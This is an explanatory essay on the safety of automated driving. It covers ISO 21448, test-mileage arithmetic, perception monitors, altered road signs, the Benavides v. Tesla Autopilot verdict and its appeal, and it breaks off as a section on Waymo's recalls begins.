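When carmakers began selling cars that interpret their surroundings, they already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262. It covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a coding mistake that freezes a program. Engineers work out what could happen if each part failed, then add checks, backups or better components until the remaining risk is acceptable. The introduction to a newer standard, ISO 21448, explains that this approach assumes the car is safe as long as everything works as intended (ISO, 2022).

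A car with learned perception can be dangerous even when every part works, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. The newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO published a forerunner in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The full standard extends the forerunner to all levels of automation and adds a chapter on the period after release.

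### Insufficiencies and triggers

ISO 21448 replaces the idea of a fault with that of a functional insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, such as a sensor's short range. As an example of a gap, ISO describes a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included that sign in its specification. The two kinds of insufficiency are hard to separate in a trained classifier, because nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like and the training images serve as part of the specification.

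An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until the car meets a triggering condition. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on other circumstances, such as how closely another car is following.

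Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are known and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas, and the table adds examples for a car that reads signs.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A clean stop sign in daylight |
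| 2 | Known, hazardous | A worn speed sign that the camera has misread in tests |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A mark on a sign that nobody has tried and the camera would misread |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untried mark that makes no difference |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps. Engineers specify the system, identify dangerous behaviour it could show, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then search for insufficiencies and triggers. If they find a serious one, they change the design and start again from the specification. For the worn speed sign, they could retrain the camera's model, or stop cruise control from adopting a new limit until the driver confirms it.

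Once the design seems good enough, the maker tests it in the known hazardous scenarios and looks for unknown ones, mainly by driving on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. After release, the maker must keep monitoring the cars, partly to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

### Misuse that makers must expect

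Drivers can cause or worsen these hazards by using a system in ways its maker did not intend. If a car fails to react to a stop sign because the driver switched on a highway feature in a city, ISO calls the driver's action direct misuse, since it contributes to the car's dangerous behaviour. Falling asleep while a hands-free system steers is indirect misuse, which makes an error harder to correct. Both are misuse whether or not the car has technology to prevent them.

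ISO 21448 requires makers to account for foreseeable misuse. Engineers must treat such misuse, when direct, as a possible trigger of hazardous behaviour. When it is indirect, a car's inability to prevent or detect it is a functional insufficiency. A driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect a sleeping driver therefore needs the same attention as a forward camera that fails to detect a lorry.

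ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A draft summarised by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking for hands on the wheel. Courts need not follow this exclusion, and a jury could find the abuse foreseeable if the maker knows that many owners buy such devices.

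### How many miles would be enough

Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, but engineers can estimate how often the car runs into one. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that this chance stays constant and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

This probability falls to 5% when nF = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate F is at most 3/n. If F were higher, the chance of driving that far without a failure would be less than 5%.

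*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Even a car with half the human fatality rate would probably fail this test, because it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for a test that allows deaths. A company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer. Driving that far would take the same fleet roughly 500 years.

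Injuries are far more common, so testing claims about injury rates takes less driving. Ruling out a rate above the reported human one takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and proving a 20% improvement takes 161 million. Waymo reported about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, and no national rule requires them to disclose it.

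ISO 21448 contains the same formula in an annex, with emergency braking as the example. A system that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, so engineers can require that it brake falsely no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. If people cause one every 2 million miles, the system must cover 6 million miles without braking falsely. If it brakes falsely once, it fails, and the engineers may have to modify it and begin a new test. They can't extend the old test, because that would raise the chance of an unsafe system passing by luck.

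Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to shorten such tests. One takes into account that most false braking hurts nobody:

acceptable rate of false braking = acceptable rate of collisions ÷ (chance that a car is close behind × chance that its driver can't stop in time)

If these chances are one in five and one in four, the acceptable rate of false braking rises 20-fold, to once per 100,000 miles, and the test shrinks to 300,000 miles. This shorter test depends on both estimates being accurate, and it is too short if the system tends to brake falsely in heavy traffic, where cars follow closely. Betschinske and colleagues found a gap or a substantial weakness in every method they examined and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

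### Changed software and chosen scenes

Test miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. A fleet of 1,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in 15 months, but if the company updates the software every three months, each version drives only about 55 million. Driving that far without a fatality rules out only rates above 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles after a small update seems excessive, because most behaviour probably stays the same. But retraining adjusts parameters throughout a model and can change how it interprets images that the developers never meant to affect.

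Engineers have tried to calculate how much old evidence should count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves to a new setting rather than one with new software. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new setting, down from 14% in the old one, yet 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting counted as only about 120 in the new one. That figure depends on how much prior confidence engineers have in the car and in the comparison between the settings, so it can't be applied directly to a software update.

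An attacker undermines the calculation more thoroughly. Another of the methods for shortening tests splits the failure rate in two:

failures per mile = triggers per mile × chance of failure at each trigger

Suppose a certain strip of tape always makes a car misread a speed limit, and that such a strip occurs by accident once in 10 billion miles. A 275-million-mile test would have about a 97% chance of never encountering one, and the company would be right to call the accidental risk tiny. But someone who learns of the fault can put the tape on a sign on a busy road, where every car with that software will misread it. The tape is as likely to cause a misreading as before, but how often cars encounter it now depends on the attacker, and no amount of past driving can measure that.

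Testers can still measure the other half of the formula by presenting the car with altered signs on a closed track. They have to search for damaging changes as an attacker would, but they don't need to estimate how many attackers exist.

### Written arguments for safety

No single test is enough, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and centers on the safety case. It sets no required mileage, but the company must state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them and record its assumptions, so that an independent assessor can look for gaps.

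*When and How Severely* (2026) argues, in a small example, that a learned driving model plans acceptably in each of six scenarios when its sensors are noisy. The paper sets a noise limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe errors, and a scenario passes only if the model meets both conditions. Measurements support each step of the argument, and the paper matches them to clauses of ISO 21448. The separate limits were useful because a single limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four.

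An assessor could accept every measurement in such an argument and still reject a broader claim. Tests with sensor noise do not show how the model would respond to a pattern computed to mislead it. A good safety case would include separate evidence about attacks or state plainly that it does not cover them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the guidance on faults and insufficiencies to machine learning models in road vehicles, and covers how developers select and check their data. In the blue flower example from the opening section, developers would need to ask which colours will appear in use before trusting a test set that contains only one.

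### Monitors that miss, and monitors that never stop warning

A company can also install a monitor, a second program that checks the perception model during driving and warns when its output seems unreliable. The car can then slow down, hand control to a driver or stop.

The oldest approach, flagging unfamiliar inputs, now works well on some tests. *LARAD* (2026) looks for unknown objects on the road, pixel by pixel. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to such objects, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other pixels on one standard benchmark, and a rival system wrongly flagged 2.0%. However, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks score only the road and pavement. A good score is therefore little evidence that a monitor would notice something odd about a sign on a pole.

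Detecting unfamiliar images is also not a reliable way to detect errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect when a common object detector had missed a person in everyday photographs. Three standard novelty detectors scored between 52.5 and 54.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. The object detector often missed people in ordinary scenes, where these monitors had nothing unusual to detect.

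Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. The monitor, which compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model, scored 92.9. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted as safe, up from 64.3% in all pictures. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

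Results from driving data are weaker. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that examines a lidar detector's internal signals over four successive frames, and tested it on 6,019 frames from city driving. In 15% of those frames, the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The table scales the monitor's results to 1,000 frames, about 153 of which would contain such an error.

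| Share of errors the monitor catches | Errors it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 31 | 425 |
| 90% | 15 | 544 |
| 95% | 8 | 643 |

The data contain two frames per second, so at the strictest setting the car would receive more than one false alarm every second. At the loosest setting, the monitor would miss half the errors and still raise a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. Using the detector's own confidence as a warning was worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safeguard. The detector would find many missed objects in the next frame, so an error in one frame is much less serious than a crash.

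False alarms matter because the car usually responds to a warning by moving to what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, often a stop at the roadside or in the lane. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, the hazard in ISO's braking example. Designers could reserve stopping for repeated or severe warnings and have the car slow down for the rest, but then it may react too late to a real error.

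None of these results measures performance against an attacker. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an input designed to fool both the detector and the general-purpose model could evade their monitor. The record of earlier detectors suggests that a determined attacker would succeed.

### Which standard covers a taped sign

A sign damaged by a storm falls under ISO 21448. According to a table in its introduction, the standard covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather and "passive infrastructure", as well as insufficiencies in artificial intelligence. The table assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and ISO 21448 expressly excludes "cybersecurity threats". Neither the table nor the exclusion mentions a sign that somebody has deliberately altered.

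The wording of the standards supports an argument for applying either ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario and does not require it to arise by accident. A strip of tape meets that definition whoever put it there, and the camera's misreading is a functional insufficiency either way. But the person with the tape is attacking the car, and ISO 21448's definition of misuse excludes using the system with the intention to cause harm. ISO/SAE 21434, however, concerns the security of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and this attacker never touches them, breaks a password or sends the car a message.

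Altered signs therefore fall between the two standards, and the most workable reading assigns each case according to the weakness it exploits. McAfee's strip of tape resembled ordinary damage, so the camera's misreading of it belongs under ISO 21448 even if no attacker exists. An infrared pattern computed for a particular model has almost no accidental equivalent, so it belongs with the security team. Many cases will need both teams, one to find which marks the camera misreads and the other to judge how easily an attacker could find and use them. The risk is that each team will leave the problem to the other.

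A revision could settle the matter, but the plans so far do not suggest it will. ISO marked *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) for revision on 14 October 2025. The project page for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, shows that it is at an early stage and that its scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. The 2022 edition remains in force until ISO finishes the revision.

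### What compliance is worth in court

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and following one does not protect a company from being sued. The British edition of ISO 21448's forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

In American negligence cases, compliance with an industry standard is generally evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radio receivers, even though most of the industry had not adopted them. Compliance tends to matter less under strict liability, and Pennsylvania's courts have excluded evidence of it in those cases.

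ISO 21448 would be a fairly weak defense even if a judge admitted it as evidence, because it lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. It defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts" and sets no maximum rate of injury. A company could set a lenient safety target and follow every step of the standard, and a jury could still find the target too low.

The records the standard requires may matter more than compliance itself. Engineers have to write down the triggers they considered, the changes they made and the risk they accepted. If worn or taped signs are on the list of triggers, the maker foresaw the problem and will have to defend its response. If they are missing from a list drawn up after McAfee published its tests in 2020, the maker will have to explain why it left out a fault that others had already found.

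## Benavides v. Tesla: driver assistance on a road it was not designed for

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal crash and assigned the other 67% to the driver, George McGee. On 25 April 2019 McGee looked away from the road while reaching for a dropped phone, and his Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

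Unlike Uber's prototype, McGee's car was a product on sale, so Benavides's estate and Angulo could sue its maker under strict product liability. The most detailed account of the case is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, dated 26 June. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and expert opinions could go to the jury. At that stage, a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, and reads disputed evidence in their favour. The order is therefore a good guide to what both sides accepted, but it does not settle what they disputed.

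### What the car detected

Card Sound Road is a rural road with one lane each way, several curves and almost no lighting. Pedestrians use it, and drivers often stop at its edge. McGee had switched on Autopilot. Its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control managed the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and its Autosteer kept the car in its lane. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee remained the driver.

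The cruise control was limited to 45 mph off the highway. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator.

Both sides agreed that, while McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the line painted on the road beside it, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake, although its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. A message appeared on the screen, but no reason for the shutoff was recorded.

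Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. Measurements from a reconstruction for Tesla suggest that the Tahoe stood about 42 metres beyond the sign. The car had roughly 103 metres left before the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds at its speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's system, would have stopped it in about 55 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to an alarm would barely have stopped in time, and one who took 2.5 seconds would have hit the Tahoe at a little under 40 mph. These figures are approximate, but they support the testimony of the plaintiffs' other main expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, that an alarm or braking at the moment of detection would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

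Recognition was therefore not the main failure. Tesla explained that its warning and braking systems responded to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a stationary one. Perception may still have contributed, since Moore thought the Tahoe's angle, the poor light, the car's speed and a lack of lane information probably explained why the systems did not activate. But Autopilot in 2019 did not stop for stop signs, so training the car on more pictures of them would not have helped much.

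### A road type the car could identify

The plaintiffs' central complaint was that McGee could use Autopilot on Card Sound Road, which was outside the system's operational design domain. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Tesla had also described suitable roads as having a centre divider and clear lane markings. Card Sound Road had no divider, and it had cross traffic, sharp bends, cyclists and pedestrians.

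Moore argued that Tesla could easily have prevented this particular misuse, not that a product is defective whenever somebody can misuse it. The car's navigation system could determine the class of road, its curvature and its speed limit, and Tesla already used such information to restrict speed. Autosteer also had a state called "Unavailable", which the software could have applied on Card Sound Road. Tesla already blocked the feature when a seat belt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off. According to Cummings, Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to its intended roads and had chosen not to.

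Engineers call such a restriction geofencing. General Motors already used it for Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. In 2017, after a fatal crash in another Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, had recommended that makers of Level 2 systems limit them to the conditions for which they were designed. It sent the recommendation to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

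Tesla answered that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use its features, as SAE's guidance states. Neither SAE nor ISO recommended geofencing for such systems. Tesla added that Super Cruise was a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed tighter limits. Bloom left these arguments to the jury. In Florida too, compliance with industry standards is evidence but not proof. She also observed that Tesla would not have built its other locks if it thought the driver's judgement was always enough.

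In ISO 21448's terms, McGee's use of a highway feature on this road was direct misuse. Tesla would have struggled to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because its 45 mph limit on cruise control off the highway makes sense only if the company expected people to use the system there.

Cummings also argued, less convincingly, that Autopilot was effectively blind away from highways because, by her reading of the manual, Tesla had labelled barriers for its vision system only on or near them. That is hard to reconcile with a recording in which the car detected nearly everything that mattered. The better argument is that a system designed for limited-access highways rarely needs to deal with cross traffic or a road that ends, so drivers who rely on it at a T-junction are relying on an ability that Tesla did not build.

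### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

Autopilot measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were paying attention. After three warnings, it locked them out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, about one for every 100-mile commute. To end a lockout, he pulled over and shifted into park, then back into drive. He was usually back on Autopilot within two or three minutes. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

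Moore argued that the lockout should have lasted a week, and that McGee would then either have been without Autopilot on the day of the crash or have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that a longer lockout would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but left it to the jury, because an expert's opinion must be reliable but need not be certain. By the time of the order, Tesla had introduced a one-week suspension, which made it harder for the company to claim there was no evidence that such a policy would work.

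McGee could also have learned to satisfy the sensor without watching the road. The car detected his hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that a faster warning about missing hands would have made no difference. Cummings argued from the same fact that the sensor measured the wrong thing, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. She thought a camera aimed at the driver's face would have detected his inattention sooner. After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had similarly called steering force a poor substitute for measuring a driver's engagement.

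### What an ordinary buyer would expect

Florida's consumer-expectations test covers a product's intended use and any other reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court refused to also require plaintiffs to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

That decision mattered most for the complaint that the car had failed to warn or brake. Tesla argued that Moore could not name any other car that would have done what he wanted. In a state that requires plaintiffs to show a safer alternative design, that could have defeated this part of the claim. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not need to show an alternative. They had to show that a reasonable consumer in McGee's place would have expected an alarm, or braking in time to avoid the crash. The geofencing complaint depended less on the rule, because the plaintiffs could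 cite General Motors as a carmaker that used geofencing.

Tesla had done much to raise expectations of Autopilot. It said in a 2016 commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That year its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, even if the camera could not identify the object, which he suggested might be "an alien spaceship". He thought that braking would probably work better with Autopilot on than off. A parked Tahoe is a much easier case than an object the camera cannot identify. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

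There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, but the test concerns an ordinary consumer. There was less evidence about what ordinary consumers believed. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings treated this as a sign of confusion, although a large majority did not hold that belief. The survey is also little help in deciding whether people expected the car to brake for a parked car, because that is a much smaller task than driving itself.

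The same evidence supported a second claim, that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and found that reasonable people could disagree. A juror might think that McGee saw himself as responsible for the car but trusted Autopilot to take over when needed, as a captain trusts his first mate.

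Tesla also pointed out that McGee had not read the manual's warnings. In Florida this normally defeats a claim about their wording, unless the user did not read them because the maker presented them poorly. The plaintiffs replied that the manual existed only in electronic form and was hard to find. According to Cummings, McGee did not know that he could open it on the car's touchscreen.

### Claims and opinions the judge rejected

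Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial, along with the request for punitive damages. She ruled for Tesla on defective manufacture, because the problem was not specific to this one Model S, and on negligent misrepresentation, because McGee did not believe that Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car.

Bloom also excluded some expert opinions. Tesla described Autosteer as "beta", a word software companies use for a product that is nearly complete. Moore wanted to tell the jury that Tesla had exposed McGee to a significant risk by letting him use beta software on the road. Bloom excluded this opinion because Moore had said that it "speaks for itself" and had not explained what Tesla meant by "beta" or why a beta version would be more dangerous than a finished one. She let Cummings discuss the subject because Tesla had not challenged Cummings's opinion on it.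 To support Moore's opinion, an expert would have needed evidence about the software, such as which situations Tesla had tested and how often the system failed in them.

For a similar reason, Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla gave new owners too little training. Moore had not said what the training should have covered or how it would have reduced the risk. Bloom admitted much the same opinion from Cummings because it had more support. Cummings cited Tesla's own experts, who acknowledged that drivers learned the system mainly by trial and error, and she noted that other manufacturers had announced training for their dealers.

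Bloom also excluded some of Tesla's evidence. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington had tested the warning and braking systems of a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. In his first tests, the cars approached the back of a target vehicle in their own lane, in daylight, at 25 mph. Bloom excluded these tests because McGee had approached the side of a vehicle at night, nearly 40 mph faster. She admitted the later tests, which were run with a Tahoe, in the dark, at about 60 mph.

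Even in the admitted tests, Harrington had left the cars' driver-assistance features off. The fairness of that comparison depended on whether McGee had suspended his car's emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. The two sides disagreed about this, though they agreed that he had pressed it by no more than 20% and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. Bloom left the question to the jury.

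### Tesla's case against the driver

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and his own statements helped its case. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking and had dropped his phone. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He lived a few miles from the junction. He also testified that he had known before the crash that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to a stop sign.

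He had also chosen to drive at 62 mph when the system would have held the car to 45. A car needs almost twice the distance to stop from 62 mph as from 45. In Tesla's view, he was driving the car himself because his foot was on the accelerator and his hand was on the wheel, and the display had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake. The law required him to watch the road regardless of which features were on.

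The plaintiffs' experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash and that, in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so. Moore accepted that a lockout or a geofence would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that drivers of ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would not have used his phone in a car without Autopilot. She knew of no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than others.

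Bloom still refused to rule that McGee was the only cause. Under Florida law, a harm can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. Moore reasoned that if Autopilot had been unavailable, McGee would have had to steer the car himself and would probably have paid more attention.

This is plausible, since few people would bend down to the floor of a car at 62 mph with nothing keeping it in its lane. But the car's records can't confirm it. They show that McGee was often inattentive with Autopilot on, but he used it for 84% to 91% of his driving time, which leaves little driving without it for comparison. It is therefore uncertain whether fencing Autopilot off from Card Sound Road, which Tesla could clearly have done, would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. The other main complaint was that the car should have braked.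 Timely braking would almost certainly have helped, but the plaintiffs had not shown that any car on sale in 2019 would have braked.

### How the jury divided the damages

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla's design defective. Law360 described the verdict as the first to reach that conclusion about Autopilot. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its 33% share, or $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Some early reports gave $329 million because they included McGee's share.

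In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury had reached a different result in a lawsuit by Justine Hsu, a Tesla owner. Her Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on, and she blamed Autopilot and the airbag for her injuries. Tesla replied that its manual warned against using the system on city streets. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

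Both drivers had used Autopilot on roads that Tesla said were unsuitable for it, so that fact alone does not decide such cases. One obvious difference is that Hsu, who was hurt, had chosen to use the system and could have read its warnings, while Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of their damages, but they had done nothing to justify reducing it further, and no warning in a manual could have protected them. The evidence and the law also differed between the two trials, so comparing them can't show how much it mattered who was hurt.

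### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that she should not have let the jury hear about Musk's statements, other crashes that it considered too different, or its handling of data from the car. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

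She denied Tesla's motion in February 2026 (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026). According to Electrek, she found that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for the company or order a new trial. If the court upheld Tesla's liability, they wanted it to cancel the punitive damages or reduce them to three times the compensation Tesla owed. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

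Business groups made the case at greater length on the same day in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The groups argue that in 2019 ordinary buyers did not expect geofencing, a camera watching the driver, or braking for hazards outside the lane, and that such braking would have caused more false alarms. They say the verdict creates a perverse incentive, since Tesla might have avoided liability by selling the car without Autopilot.

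The argument about braking is strong, and the incentive is a real concern. The argument is weaker against geofencing, which needed no new invention because the car already had the road data and a way to disable Autosteer. The comparison with a car that lacks Autopilot also leaves out the plaintiffs' main point, that Autopilot changes what drivers do. A driver without Autopilot who reaches for the floor soon leaves the lane, so he has a strong reason not to try.

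The punitive damages are the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The business groups rely on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages. That court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. It ruled before any trial, whereas the Miami jury had heard all the evidence. However, a federal court applying Florida law normally follows decisions of the state's appeals courts.

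The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. This does not settle whether punitive damages were justified, because they depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a party with a third of the fault may still have behaved very badly.

The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the whole $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The business groups say she should have applied it only to Tesla's share. They cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the jury awarded $300,000 in compensation and found the defendant half responsible. The Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the defendant's $150,000 share. The groups also argue that when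 the compensation is already large, the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount. The table shows what Tesla would owe if its liability stands.

| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded them | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
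| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

The first three outcomes below the jury's award would leave the defect finding in place. Only a reversal on liability or a new trial would reopen the question of whether Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads like this one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Florida's legislature may change the rules for later crashes. Electrek reports that one bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them. It died in committee in March 2026 but could return. Tesla has kept some disputes away from juries by settling them. In September 2026 it settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

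## Waymo's recalls and its exclusion from California freeways

The jury's verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash in Key Largo. Regulators can act within days, and before anyone is hurt. In 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly took up failures by the driverless taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet.

### What makes a vehicle defective under federal law

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. A flaw in how a vehicle performs can be a defect, just as a cracked part can. A maker that finds a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, and must fix it free of charge. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. The National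 Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash, can only make recommendations.

The Act does not require an injury or carelessness. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures caused by foreseeable misuse. Relevant facts include how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much safe driving depends on the part.

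Driving past a stopped school bus is a traffic offence for a human driver, but it can be a defect in the vehicle's equipment when software is driving. In its recall reports, Waymo therefore lists the driving system as the recalled product and says 100% of the affected cars have the defect.

Waymo owns its whole fleet and carries out these recalls by sending new software to every car rather than bringing cars into a workshop. It sometimes sends the software before it has decided to hold a recall. The recall still creates a public record of what went wrong and when the company knew, and NHTSA can later check whether the fix worked.

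A manufacturer that can't yet fix a defect can limit where its cars drive. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which shrinks what engineers call the operational design domain. NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

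### Stopped school buses

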